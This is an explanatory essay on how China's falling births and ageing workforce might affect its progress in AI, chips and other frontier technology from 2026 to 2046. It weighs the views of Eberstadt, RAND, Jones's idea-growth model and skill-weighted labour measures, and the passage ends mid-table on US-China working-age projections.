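# How demographic decline could shape China's capacity for frontier technology, 2026 to 2046

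## China's shrinking population and its links to advanced technology

China is the second most populous country, after India. It had 1.405 billion people at the end of 2025, 3.39 million fewer than a year earlier, and its population has fallen every year since 2022. The government wants China to be among the leaders in artificial intelligence, advanced chips, biotechnology and other difficult fields. Analysts disagree about how much a smaller, older population will hinder this goal from 2026 to 2046. Some expect China to run short of young researchers, savings or public money before it reaches that goal. Others think better education, the country's size and automation will make up for the decline.

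### Frontier technology and catching up

Frontier technology is technology at the limit of what anyone can currently build, such as the strongest AI models and the most advanced chips. China already has a very large high-tech industry, but frontier technology is a much narrower category. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) reports that Chinese factories made 484 billion integrated circuits in 2025, 10.9 percent more than the year before. That total includes both the simple chips in products like rice cookers and the chips that train AI models, and only the latter are frontier technology.

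A country catches up in a field when its best product matches the best in the world. Followers have an easier task than leaders because they know the product can be built, can read published papers and take apart rival products, and often have engineers who trained abroad. Leaders have nobody to copy, so moving the frontier depends more on original research, while catching up depends mostly on money and large numbers of competent engineers. Ageing could affect the two differently. The catch-up window is the span of years in which China could reach the frontier before ageing weakens its ability to do so.

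China is close behind the United States in AI. As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from China and trail the American leaders by some months. The true gap is probably wider, since the American companies have stronger models that they have not released. Even so, a lag of months is short compared with the decades over which a population ages, and a shrinking workforce has not stopped Chinese developers from getting this close.

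### The counts for 2025, and what a cohort is

The bureau recorded 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025. The difference accounts for the entire 3.39 million fall in population, because migration hardly matters at this scale. At the end of the year, 851 million people were aged 16 to 59, the official Chinese definition of working age, and 323 million were 60 or over. *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), puts the change from 2024 at 6.6 million fewer people of working age and 13 million more aged 60 or over. The working-age population therefore shrank by about 0.8 percent in the year, roughly three times as fast as the total population, which shrank by 0.24 percent.

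China's birth cohorts, the groups of people born in the same year or span of years, differ in size far more than those of most countries because famine, baby booms and birth control followed one another within a few decades. About 27 million people were born in 1965 and about 16 million in 2009. In 2025 the survivors of the 1965 cohort turned 60 and left the working-age group, while the much smaller 2009 cohort turned 16 and entered it. Children born today will not reach working age for sixteen years, so changes in the birth rate cannot affect this exchange until then.

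Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. They calculate it by adding up the birth rates of women of every age in a single year, so it describes that year rather than the life of any actual woman. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable. Two children replace their parents, and the extra fraction makes up for girls who die before they have children and for the slight surplus of boys at birth. At a rate of 1.0, each generation is a little less than half the size of the one before.

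| Year | Births (millions) | Total fertility rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 19.7 | 1.80 |
| 2013 | 17.8 | 1.71 |
| 2014 | 19.0 | 1.77 |
| 2015 | 16.6 | 1.67 |
| 2016 | 18.8 | 1.77 |
| 2017 | 17.7 | 1.80 |
| 2018 | 15.2 | 1.54 |
| 2019 | 14.7 | 1.50 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 1.24 |
| 2021 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| 2022 | 9.6 | 1.03 |
| 2023 | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| 2024 | 9.5 | – |
| 2025 | 7.9 | below 1.0 |

The births are official figures, and those for the earlier years include a correction the bureau made after the 2020 census found many more children than the yearly birth reports implied. The correction added 970,000 births to the figure for 2016 and 420,000 to that for 2017, according to LatestLY's *China revises birth data for 2011-19 after 2020 census*. The fertility rates up to 2023 come from *Fertility Rate, Total for China*, a series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis,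 and the last entry comes from BOFIT. These rates are estimates, and other series differ by a tenth or so. The census, for example, gave 1.3 for 2020. The peak in 2012 and the small recovery in 2024 both fell in years of the dragon, which many Chinese families consider a lucky time to have a child.

A child born in 2025 will be 21 in 2046. Someone who finishes a doctorate at 28 in 2046 was born in 2018, when China still had more than 15 million births. People born during the steep part of the fall in births will therefore reach the age at which people begin research only at the very end of the period. Most of the people who will do China's research before then are already at school, at university or at work.

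### Why births fell

The one-child policy, enforced from about 1980 to 2015, is the best-known cause of China's population decline. It held most urban couples to one child and allowed many rural couples two. It now affects births mainly through the smaller number of potential mothers. About 144 million people were born from 1985 to 1990 and were 25 to 30 years old in 2015. About 117 million were born from 1995 to 2000 and reached the same ages in 2025. The policy does not explain all of that difference, because fertility had already fallen from 5.75 children per woman in 1970 to 2.6 in 1980, before the policy could have had much effect.

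The falling number of women of childbearing age explains only a small part of the recent collapse in births. The American research firm Rhodium Group, in *China's Demographic Future Is Now*, counts 13 percent fewer of these women than a decade ago, while births more than halved. If births had fallen only in proportion to the number of women, China would have recorded about 14 million in 2025. Accounting for the smaller number of women in their late twenties lowers that to perhaps 13.5 million, still far above the actual 7.92 million. The rest of the fall comes from women having fewer children or having them later.

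Births in China depend largely on marriage because few children are born outside it, according to the demographer Jiang Quanbao in Yicai Global's *China's First Marriages Rebound Above 10 Million*. Marriage registrations fell from a peak of 13.47 million in 2013 to 6.1 million in 2024. The average age of people marrying rose from 32.4 in 2018 to 34 in 2024, and the average age of women giving birth rose from 28.4 to 30.1, according to Rhodium Group. Registrations rose to 6.76 million in 2025, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency, but part of the increase may be due to a rule change that May, which let couples register anywhere in the country. Couples registered 3.275 million marriages in the first half of 2026, 264,000 fewer than in the same period of 2025, according to Global Times' *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year* (2026).

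When women postpone births, the fertility rate falls even if each woman eventually has as many children as she would have had anyway, because births move from this year's count into a later one. Demographers roughly correct for this by dividing the rate by one minus the yearly rise in the average age at birth. That age rose by 1.7 years over the six years to 2024, or about 0.28 a year, so a measured rate of 1.0 becomes 1.0 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.4. This is probably too high, because part of the rise in age reflects second children born after the one-child policy ended, and some women who postpone a birth never have it. Even 1.4 is a third below replacement.

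Policy has done little to raise births since. The government allowed all married couples to have two children from 2016, and births rose for one year and then fell for seven in a row. *China's fertility change*, a scholarly analysis of several fertility measures, attributes the fall mainly to couples wanting few children and having them later, with the COVID-19 pandemic adding to the drop after 2019. Urbanization also lowers births because children cost more in cities. About 43 percent of the population lived in cities in 2005 and 68 percent in 2025, according to The Standard's *China's population drops for fourth year as fewer babies born*. Since 2025 parents have received 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three. Rhodium Group doubts that this will do much and points to Singapore, which has long offered everything Beijing is now introducing and whose fertility rate reached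 a new low of 0.87 in 2025.

### Three definitions of working age

Chinese statistics define working age as 16 to 59, which follows the old retirement age of 60 for men. The United Nations uses 15 to 64. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) model of ageing, like some other economic models, uses 20 to 59, on the grounds that most people in China under 20 are still in school and few do much paid work. The choice changes the figures a good deal. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026), based on a sample of 20.5 million people in November 2025, allows a comparison of these definitions on one date.

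| Working age | Used in | People | Share of population | Older people per 100 of working age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–59 | Chinese statistics | 852 million | 61% | 38 (aged 60 and over) |
| 15–64 | UN statistics | 968 million | 69% | 23 (aged 65 and over) |
| 20–59 | IMF model | about 790 million | about 56% | about 41 (aged 60 and over) |

The figure for ages 20 to 59 is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the 64 million births recorded for 2006 to 2009 from the official count for ages 16 to 59. The last column shows old-age dependency ratios, the number of old people per 100 people of working age. Changing the definition alone can nearly double the ratio, so claims that China has 38 or 23 old people per 100 workers may both be correct for the same date.

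Published old-age dependency ratios differ even when they use the same definition. BOFIT gives 21 people aged 65 and over per 100 aged 15 to 64, and the sociologist Emma Zang, in *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?*, expected 21.7 for 2026, but the 2025 survey already gives 23. The first two figures are probably lower because they rest on UN estimates made before the survey. Rhodium Group gives the inverse, 4.4 people of working age for each elderly person in 2024, which is equivalent to about 23 elderly people per 100 of working age.

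The start and apparent speed of the decline also depend on how working age is defined. On the Chinese measure, ages 16 to 59, the working-age population has been shrinking since 2012 (BOFIT, 2025). On the measure of 15 to 64, Zang dates the peak to 2014. The group aged 16 to 59 is now falling by millions a year, while the group aged 15 to 64 is nearly level because so few people are turning 65. Those reaching 65 in 2025 and 2026 were born in 1960 and 1961, when the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrial campaign of 1958, cut births to about 14 million and 12 million. The 15 to 64 group will not stay level for long, because births jumped to 25 million in 1962 and almost 30 million in 1963, and those cohorts start to reach 65 in 2027.

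These definitions all count people by age, whether or not they work. Many people under 22 are students, many farmers work past 65, and in 2025 China began very gradually raising its retirement ages. The bureau counted 725 million employed people at the end of that year, well below any of the three totals.

### The demographic dividend

For some decades after a country's birth rate falls, it has few children to raise and not yet many old people to support. Economists call the resulting extra economic growth the demographic dividend, which takes two forms.

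Output per person equals output per worker multiplied by the share of the population that works, so a rising share raises output per person even if nobody becomes more productive. China benefited from this until about 2010, when 74.5 percent of the people in its census were aged 15 to 64. By November 2025 that age group's share was 68.9 percent. With output per worker unchanged and the same proportion of the age group working, this decline alone would have lowered output per person by about 7.5 percent over fifteen years, or half a percentage point a year. That loss is modest compared with actual growth, which was 5.1 percent per person in 2025.

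In 2010, China had 22 children under 15 and 12 people aged 65 or over for every 100 people of working age. In 2025 it still had 22 children for every 100, but 23 people aged 65 or over. Falling births have so far spared working adults some of the cost of raising children, which has hidden part of the cost of ageing. This saving lasts only until the children who were not born would have started work.

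The other form of the dividend works through saving. People who expect a long retirement with few children to support them save more while they earn. Their savings pay for factories, machines and laboratories, which make each worker more productive. The motive is strong in China because life expectancy at birth has passed 79 years, while men have until now retired at 60 and most women earlier. It is harder to date the end of this form than the end of the first. People tend to save most in their last decades of work, and the very large cohorts born between 1962 and 1975 were aged 50 to 63 in 2025, so many of them are still earning and saving. The dividend should fade as they retire and begin to spend their savings, which the oldest are already doing and which will continue into the late 2030s. How quickly it fades depends on how fast retired people spend their savings and on whether the money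 was invested usefully.

### From population to technology

A smaller and older population affects AI models and chip plants indirectly, through a few channels. Disagreement over China's prospects is largely about how strong each channel is.

The most obvious link is the number of researchers. This depends on the size of each cohort, the share that gets advanced training, the share of those who take up research and stay in China, and the length of their careers. A smaller cohort can therefore produce as many researchers as a larger one. For example, 1.2 million people take a research degree if 5 percent of a cohort of 24 million do so, or 7.5 percent of a cohort of 16 million. China has had room to raise this share because its older cohorts had little schooling, but the room shrinks as the share rises. In 2025, 272 million people, 19 percent of the population, had a university or junior college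 education.

If scientists and engineers do their most original work when they are young, an older research workforce would make fewer discoveries that open new fields than a younger one of the same size. Experience has the opposite effect, and older people also hold more of the senior posts, where they can help or hinder younger researchers.

Ageing could also affect the supply of capital for chip plants and the data centres that train AI models, which need large investments, funded by savings, before they earn anything. If retired people spend their savings, the saving rate (the share of income that people do not consume) will tend to fall. But an ageing country also needs fewer new flats, roads and ordinary factories, so the demand for savings may fall too. It is unclear whether supply or demand would fall faster.

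Research spending depends on the size of the economy and on research intensity, the share of GDP spent on research and development. If intensity stays the same, research spending grows only as fast as GDP. China's GDP in 2025 was 140 trillion yuan, so each tenth of a percentage point of research intensity was worth 140 billion yuan a year. Pensions and health care compete with research for public funds, and they require more as each large cohort retires.

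Technology can also offset some effects of population decline. Robots can take over factory work, and AI can do a growing share of research, so total research effort might rise even as the number of researchers falls. China's output of industrial robots grew by 28 percent in 2025, to 773,000. Because these substitutes for workers are themselves frontier technologies, much depends on when China develops them. Having very capable AI early will make the loss of workers matter less, while a later start will mean developing it with an older workforce and higher pension costs.

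Beijing is counting on AI and automation to offset the shrinking workforce, but Zang argues that they remove many of the entry-level jobs that used to go to new graduates, while low- and mid-skilled jobs go unfilled. She expected youth unemployment of 15 to 19 percent in 2026, although China's working-age population is shrinking by millions every year.

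## The case that ageing will leave China too little time to catch up

Analysts who expect ageing to defeat China's technological ambitions argue that new ideas come from people, and that China will have fewer young and skilled people. They also expect supporting the old to take money that research needs. They point out that China's main rival, the United States, is ageing more slowly and can draw on immigrants, and they conclude that China must reach the frontier soon or not at all. Nicholas Eberstadt, a political economist at the American Enterprise Institute, made much of this argument in an essay of March 2026. The Hoover Institution and RAND, two other American research organisations, have contributed other parts. The underlying theory comes from an economist who was writing about the whole world, not China.

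### New ideas come from people

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a barrel of oil or an hour of a surgeon's time. A better way to make a chip can help every factory that learns of it. Income per person can therefore keep rising for as long as somebody keeps finding new ideas, and finding them has so far taken people. Most models of growth built on this thought assume a constant or growing population. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens in them when the population shrinks. One version of the model rests on this formula:

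growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes people, and α is a constant. N is research effort. Jones uses the whole population for N, assuming everyone has some small chance of finding an idea, but the formula works the same way with a count of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, because some teams pursue the same ideas. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find once people have found the easy ones.

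A small example shows why the stock levels off. It uses λ = 1 and β = 3, values that Jones draws from case studies by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. A is 1 today and grows by 1 percent in the first year. Multiplying both sides of the formula by A³ moves the stock of ideas to the left and leaves only research effort on the right. Each year of work at today's level then adds a fixed 0.03 to A³. After 20 years of constant effort A³ is 1.6, and A, its cube root, is 1.17. The yearly gains in A get smaller, but constant effort still raises the stock without limit.

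If research effort falls by 1 percent a year, the second year's research adds 0.99 times as much as the first year's, the third year's adds 0.99² times as much, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … approaches 100, so all the research this shrinking workforce will ever do amounts to 100 years of work at today's level. A³ therefore stays below 1 + (100 × 0.03) = 4, and A stays below the cube root of 4, about 1.59.

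| Years from now | Constant effort: total research, in years at today's level | Constant effort: stock of ideas | Effort falling 1% a year: total research | Effort falling 1% a year: stock of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.17 | 18 | 1.16 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.36 | 39 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.59 | 63 | 1.43 |
| No end | no limit | no limit | 100 | 1.59 |

Even if ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), the stock of ideas stops growing at about 2.7 times its present size. In both versions, living standards settle at a fixed level while the population keeps shrinking, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

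The theory supports the argument about China less than it may seem to. In the example, the stock of ideas after 20 years is only about 1 percent smaller with a shrinking workforce than with a constant one. Growth slows considerably in both cases, mostly because ideas get harder to find. The damage from a shrinking workforce builds up over a century, while the race for frontier technology will run much faster. Jones also calls the result a possibility, not a forecast, and notes that AI might raise the output of ideas enough to keep growth going.

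### Fewer young and skilled people

Eberstadt's essay *China's Coming Population Crash Scrambles the Global Balance of Power* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) starts from the recent collapse in births. If the birth pattern of 2025 continued, every 100 Chinese women of childbearing age today would have 43 daughters and 18 granddaughters. The population aged 15 to 64 has shrunk by only about 1 percent since its peak more than a decade ago. Eberstadt expects it to fall by a quarter or more by 2050, a loss of roughly a quarter of a billion people. The average decline would be about 1.1 percent a year, close to the rate in the example above. The median age would reach 52, higher than any country has yet recorded, and nearly one person in three would be 65 or older.

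The age group from 18 to 23 would shrink fastest, to less than half its present size by 2050. Eberstadt is concerned with army recruitment, but people also enter university at these ages, and the effect would reach laboratories some years later.

The Hoover Institution divided China's workforce by age in an assessment from the late 2010s. Workers aged 15 to 29 are the best educated, the most at ease with technology and the most flexible about how they work, and their number is falling sharply. The number aged 30 to 49, described in the assessment as the peak age for innovation, is falling too. Workers aged 50 to 64 have the least schooling and the poorest health, and their number keeps growing until close to 2040. The workforce is therefore ageing faster than it is shrinking.

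Official birth counts give an idea of how much the population aged 30 to 49 will shrink by 2046. The largest cohorts in that group today were born from 1985 to 1990, at about 24 million a year. People who will be 30 to 34 in 2046 were born from 2012 to 2016, at about 18 million a year. That is a large drop, of nearly a quarter, but much smaller than the halving of births since 2016 might suggest.

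RAND's claims about innovation are more cautious. *China's Shifting Demographics* (2025) lists China's capacity for innovation among the things that demographic change may affect. *Can China Stop Its Demographic Slide?* (2026) warns that an older workforce might be less innovative and dynamic, which could hurt China in the race for the best AI, but adds that a shortage of workers might push China to invest more in AI and robots. Whether older researchers are less original is disputed, and the claim that China is running out of time depends heavily on the assumption that they are.

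### Old people will need more of the money

Hoover expected the number of people aged 65 and over to grow from 135 million in 2015 to 340 million in 2040. It estimated that China's unfunded pension and health care promises equalled about a year's GDP, even though many old people had little or no cover.

Families used to carry most of this cost. Eberstadt points out that only children are now having only children, so many young people will have no brothers, sisters, cousins, aunts or uncles. One grandchild may have two parents and four grandparents to look after. If relatives cannot provide the care, the state has to pay somebody else to do it or let people go without.

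Pensions and care compete with research for labour and materials as well as public funds. The economist Noah Smith points out in the blog Noahpinion that care takes real work and real goods, whoever pays for it. People who work as nurses, and the steel used in clinics and hospital beds, are not available to build chip plants. The IMF economists Bonthuis, Cao and Freudenberg project in *Population Aging and Pension Reforms in China* that pension spending could rise by nearly 10 percentage points of GDP between 2024 and 2050. Zang says Beijing is trying to fund automation, wider welfare and efforts to raise the birth rate at once from the same tight budget.

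Research would not necessarily be the first thing cut. In *Population, Power, and Security*, the RAND researchers Montoya, Atkinson and colleagues expect China to divert money from defence, education and foreign lending as its elderly population grows. They already see signs of this in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, which has cut back large projects in favour of smaller ones that pay their way. Meanwhile, Beijing has kept increasing its investment in AI and automation. So far the cuts have fallen on foreign projects that bring little return at home, and protecting frontier technology is near the top of the government's priorities.

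### A rival that ages more slowly

Beijing can spend more on schooling, AI, robots and research to make up for lost workers. Eberstadt grants this, but answers that the United States can do all the same things without the same loss of people. *China’s Demographic Trends in the Context of Economic Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes the United States, despite its low fertility and political gridlock, as less constrained than China in dealing with its population.

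Much of the American advantage comes from immigration. Montoya and colleagues report that migration adds about 0.4 percent a year to the US population and subtracts 0.03 percent from China's. They expect the American labour force to grow by about 13 percent between 2020 and 2050. Hoover judged that even large flows of immigrants from China's smaller neighbours would hardly change the size of its workforce, but that immigrants might improve its quality. Better quality may be enough in AI research, where a few thousand exceptional people can matter a great deal.

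The United States is nevertheless the older country for now. In 2025 it had 28.5 people aged 65 and over for every 100 aged 15 to 64, while China had 21.4, according to the UN estimates that Montoya and colleagues use. They expect China to pass the United States on this measure in 2036, or in 2046 if children are also counted as dependants. The 2025 survey put China's ratio higher than those estimates do, so the first of these dates may come somewhat sooner.

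The American lead also depends on politics. Montoya and colleagues cite a Congressional Budget Office projection that immigration will be the only source of US population growth after 2033, and they warn that restrictive policy could quickly erode the advantage. The comparison also works mainly for the United States, not for its main chip suppliers. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips and have some of the world's lowest fertility rates, so if a shrinking population stops a country from leading in chips, they face the same problem as China.

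### A follower can use other people's ideas

China does not have to invent everything it uses. Jones himself writes that ideas spread across borders, so a country's long-run living standards depend on the total population of all the countries that create ideas. Putting only China's headcount into the formula treats China as closed to foreign ideas.

In the earlier example, suppose China did a quarter of the world's research and its effort fell by 1 percent a year while effort elsewhere held steady. After 20 years the world's stock of ideas would be 16.6 percent larger than today, compared with 17.0 percent without the decline, so China would have nearly as much to learn from.

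The history of AI since the Hoover assessment fits this picture fairly well. Two contributors to the assessment, Kai-Fu Lee and Matt Sheehan, thought AI was moving from a period of discovery, which favoured elite American laboratories, to a period of application, which would favour China's many engineers. But much remained to be discovered, and American companies have stayed ahead in discovery, though only by months.

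Those who think China is short of time can reply that the closer a country gets to the frontier, the less technology it has left to borrow. American AI companies also keep their strongest models to themselves, and Washington restricts sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jones's remark about ideas spreading concerns living standards over generations. In a contest where a lead of several months has value, ideas that spread slowly may arrive too late to help.

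I think this reply supports a narrower conclusion than "soon or not at all". A China with a shrinking workforce could trail the leader closely for decades, provided the leader's ideas kept reaching it. But ageing makes it harder for China to take the lead and then to hold it. This is closer to Eberstadt's conclusion that demographic trends may have helped deny Beijing its chance of global primacy.

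### Acting before the decline

China began raising its retirement ages in 2025, which will delay the fall in its working-age population. By 2040 men will retire at 63 instead of 60, women in office jobs at 58 instead of 55 and women in manual jobs at 55 instead of 50 (Atkinson, Montoya and colleagues, *Pronatalist Pivot*, 2025). RAND's *China's Retirement Reform and the 2035 Statutory Working-Age Window* (2026) simulates the effect cohort by cohort and finds that the reform keeps 48 million more people below retirement age in 2035 and about 67 million more in 2043. This holds the population of legal working age roughly level until the mid-2030s, after which it falls. The extra people are all in their fifties and early sixties, so the reform helps the budget and the factories more than the supply of young researchers, and it helps only if the older people keep working.

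Hal Brands, a historian, and Michael Beckley, a political scientist, draw a more alarming conclusion from China's limited time in their book *Danger Zone* (2022). They argue that a rising power is most dangerous when it expects to stop rising. Years of fast growth raise its ambitions and alarm its neighbours. When growth slows and the neighbours join forces against it, its leaders come to believe that their position will never be better, and gambles that would otherwise look foolish start to look sensible. The book's main examples are Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941. Brands and Beckley apply the pattern to China, whose growth they expect to fade partly because of ageing, and they place the greatest danger in the 2020s.

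Montoya and colleagues similarly suggest that Beijing might move sooner on priorities such as Taiwan before its constraints tighten. The same reasoning would favour a burst of spending on chips and AI now, while China still has plenty of workers and savings to fund it.

The argument depends on what China's leaders believe, which population figures cannot establish. Leaders who trust in automation, or who think the United States is the country in decline, have good reason to wait. Stalling powers also do not always take aggressive risks. The Soviet Union responded to its stagnation in the 1980s by withdrawing from Afghanistan and giving up control of Eastern Europe.

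### How the forecast has done so far

The idea that China's power is at or near its height, often called "peak China", is now old enough to be partly checked. In May 2026, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2026) checked his own version, a 2020 prediction of a "Chinese decade" rather than a Chinese century. He had predicted that China's power would peak in the 2020s and that the balance would then shift back towards the United States.

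In the column, which DT Next reprinted, Douthat admits one clear mistake. He had expected China to gain from handling COVID-19 better than the United States, but its long lockdowns did lasting damage. He thinks the rest has held up. China has pressed the United States hard. It has a large lead in machine tools, robots, ships and drones, and its AI models are just behind the American ones. Its GDP came closest to America's in 2021, and the gap has since widened. Its birth rate has dropped much further than he expected, and in one survey 32 percent of Chinese people aged 18 to 24 wanted no children, up from 5 percent in 2012.

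The GDP comparison is weaker evidence for the role of ageing than it looks. It uses current prices and converts yuan into dollars, and since 2021 American prices have risen much faster than Chinese ones while the yuan has fallen against the dollar. In constant prices, China's output per person still grew by 5.1 percent in 2025. The population aged 15 to 64 has barely shrunk since its peak, so that decline can explain very little of the economy's performance since 2021.

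Douthat's prediction about technology has not had a real test either. He expected China to be strong in the 2020s, as did many people who thought it would keep rising. His forecast differs from theirs for the 2030s and 2040s, when the large cohorts born from 1962 onwards will have retired and the small cohorts born after 2017 will be starting work.

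## The case that education and sheer size outweigh the decline

Analysts who reject the idea of a closing window accept most of the population figures behind it but disagree about what to count. Some, mainly demographers, count skills. The people now retiring in China had little schooling, their replacements have a lot, and one well-trained worker can produce as much as several untrained ones. Others, mainly American writers on economics and strategy, compare China's workforce with the American one, which will stay far smaller for decades. Most of them expect serious trouble only towards the middle of the century or later.

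### Counting skills instead of heads

The ordinary dependency ratio divides everyone under 15 or over 64 by everyone in between. Marois, Gietel-Basten and Lutz (2021), in *China's low fertility may not hinder future prosperity*, call this misleading because it treats everyone over 65 as a burden and everyone of working age as equally productive. Their alternative is the productivity-weighted labour force dependency ratio. It divides the people outside the labour force, whatever their age, by the people in it, and counts each worker according to education:

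productivity-weighted ratio = I ÷ (W₁A₁ + W₂A₂ + … + WₖAₖ)

I is the number of people outside the labour force. A₁, A₂ and so on are the numbers of workers at each education level, and W₁, W₂ and so on are the weights for those levels. The weights come from salaries in a Chinese household survey that ran from 2010 to 2017. Marois and his co-authors compared workers of the same age, sex and survey year, and treated differences in pay between education levels as differences in productivity. The weight is 1 for workers who finished upper secondary school (high school), 0.36 for those with no education, and 2.03 for those with any postsecondary education.

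To see how the ratio works, suppose a group has ten workers and five people who do not work, one of them a student about to graduate. Four of the workers have only primary schooling, four finished upper secondary school, and two are graduates. Each graduate has a weight of 2, after rounding. *Measuring Human Capital with Productivity-Weighted Labor Force* (Marois, Gietel-Basten and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same team, has a formula that gives primary schooling a weight of about 0.4 where the average adult has ten years of school.

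| | Not working | Workers | Weighted workers | Unweighted ratio | Weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 10 | 9.6 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| One worker with primary schooling retires, the student starts work | 5 | 10 | 11.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Two workers with primary schooling retire, the student starts work | 6 | 9 | 10.8 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

When one graduate replaces one retiree, the unweighted ratio stays the same and the weighted ratio falls. The last row, in which more people retire than start work, is closer to China's future. There the unweighted ratio rises by a third and the weighted ratio by only 7 percent. The nine remaining workers are together more productive than the original ten, but they have one more person to support.

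To project the ratio for China, the 2021 study simulated about 700,000 individuals who matched the 2015 population by age, sex and education. In each five-year step, known rates set each person's chance of dying, migrating, gaining a qualification, having a child or joining the labour force. One version assumed a fertility rate of 0.8 from 2015 onwards, and the other assumed 1.7.

| Measure | Projection for China |
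|---|---|
| Ordinary ratio | From about 38 dependants per 100 people of working age to 67 by 2050 |
| Labour force ratio, unweighted | Rises more slowly and less far than the ordinary ratio |
| Productivity-weighted ratio | Almost no increase up to 2070, even with fertility of 0.8 |

The ordinary ratio has since risen further, to about 45 in the 2025 survey. The collapse in births does not overturn the weighted projection, because actual fertility stayed above 0.8 for most of the decade after 2015. Until about 2050, the projected ordinary ratio is lower with fertility at 0.8 than at 1.7, because there are fewer children to support. Better-educated women are also more likely to work, so the share of people in the labour force falls less than ageing alone would suggest.

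In a letter that Nater (2026) quotes at length in *Experts*, Marois and Lutz go further. They argue that moderately low fertility can raise living standards because each worker has more capital to use, and that the best fertility rate for material well-being in rich countries is often around 1.5 or lower. Their claim concerns income per person, but competition in frontier technology also depends on total income and population, which can both shrink while income per person stays level.

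The 2024 study compares countries' total labour forces, adjusted for skill. It multiplies the number of workers at each level of education by a weight, adds the results and adjusts the sum for how well adults in each country read. In 2020, for example, 70 million American workers had postsecondary education. Multiplied by a weight of 2.26 and a literacy adjustment of 1.37, they count as 216 million workers of average world skill. On this measure, China's lead over the United States and the European Union widens until 2040, although its labour force is shrinking.

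Marois and colleagues tested how well the measure explained past ten-year growth across countries. Together with initial GDP and capital growth, it explained 52 percent of the variation, compared with 43 percent when the working-age population was used instead. Once they allowed for fixed differences between countries and periods, the figures were 71 and 70 percent. Education clearly matters for growth, but this test gives only modest support to the weights.

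Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, makes a simpler argument. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, quotes him as saying that retiring workers have 7 to 8 years of schooling and new workers have 14, so the effective amount of labour is still growing. The figures for 2025 roughly support him. About 16 million people turned 16, and with 14 years of schooling each they will bring 224 million years of education to the workforce. The 27 million people born in 1965, some of whom had already died, had about 200 million.

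Lin's calculation will not hold for the whole period to 2046. The people who turn 60 that year were born in 1986, when China had about 24 million births, and the 7.92 million born in 2025 will turn 21. Even with 16 years of schooling each, the younger group would have 127 million years of education in total. The older group would match that with a little over five years each, and China made nine years of school compulsory the year they were born. The weighted ratio holds for longer because it counts a graduate as twice someone who finished upper secondary school, though the graduate has only a third more years of education.

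### Skilled jobs and growth in Chinese cities

A study of Chinese cities offers more direct evidence that skills now matter more than age structure. Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *China’s demographic dividend has moved from age-based labor supply to skill-based productivity*, used censuses and smaller population surveys from 2000, 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. Marois and Lutz are among the co-authors. For 289 cities with more than 90 percent of China's people, the team compared GDP per person with two ratios:

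- The age support ratio is the number of people aged 15 to 64 divided by everyone younger or older. Nationally it rose from 1.34 in 1978 to 2.69 in 2010 and has fallen since.
- The task-based skill ratio compares the amount of high-skill work, such as creative thinking, in a city's jobs with the amount of low-skill work, such as controlling machines. It rose by 2.26 percent a year from 2000 to 2020.

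Chinese censuses do not record the skills that jobs require, so the team took scores from an American database of occupations and used large language models to match 347 Chinese occupations to American ones. The skill ratio therefore measures the jobs people do rather than their diplomas, so a graduate who delivers parcels does not raise it.

Gu and colleagues then compared each city with itself over time, removing changes common to all cities and controlling for investment, patents, roads, new firms and other factors. A rise of one standard deviation in the skill ratio was associated with about 9 percent higher GDP per person, compared with about 4 percent for the same rise in the age ratio. The effect of skills was about 2.4 times that of age, and Gu and colleagues estimate that skills became the main driver around 2010.

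The two ratios also reinforce each other, which partly counts against the optimistic reading. The rise in skills went with about 11 percent more GDP per person in a city with a favourable age structure (one standard deviation above average), but less than 8 percent more in a city with an unfavourable one. The interaction comes from the share of old people, not the share of children, so an ageing city gets less out of its skilled jobs.

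The projections suggest that rising skills could offset ageing for the next few decades. With low fertility and no change in the effects of age and skills, the skill ratio would have to be about 16 percent higher in 2050 than in 2020 to make up for ageing. At its 2000 to 2020 pace, China would gain that much in about seven years. By 2080, the ratio would have to be 63 percent higher than in 2020, or roughly three times the 2020 level if a shortage of workers becomes more damaging and skills bring smaller returns each year.

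The study covers only five dates. Part of the link may also run from income to skills, because cities that grow rich attract skilled jobs, though the result held up in a statistical check for this. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Ageing and Economic Growth in China* (2025) also finds that ageing already slows China's growth but does not explain most of the slowdown. Neither study measures frontier technology. Gu and colleagues hold patents constant, which removes part of any contribution skilled workers make through invention.

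### Several Chinese workers for every American

The argument from size can be made without weighting workers by education. *China has a major working-age population advantage through at least 2075*, by Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, presents projections of the population aged 15 to 64.

| Year | China (millions) | United States (millions) | Chinese for each American |
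|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 983 | 223 | 4.4 |
| 2050 | 745 | 232 | 3.2 |
| 2075 | 468 | 235 | 2.0 |

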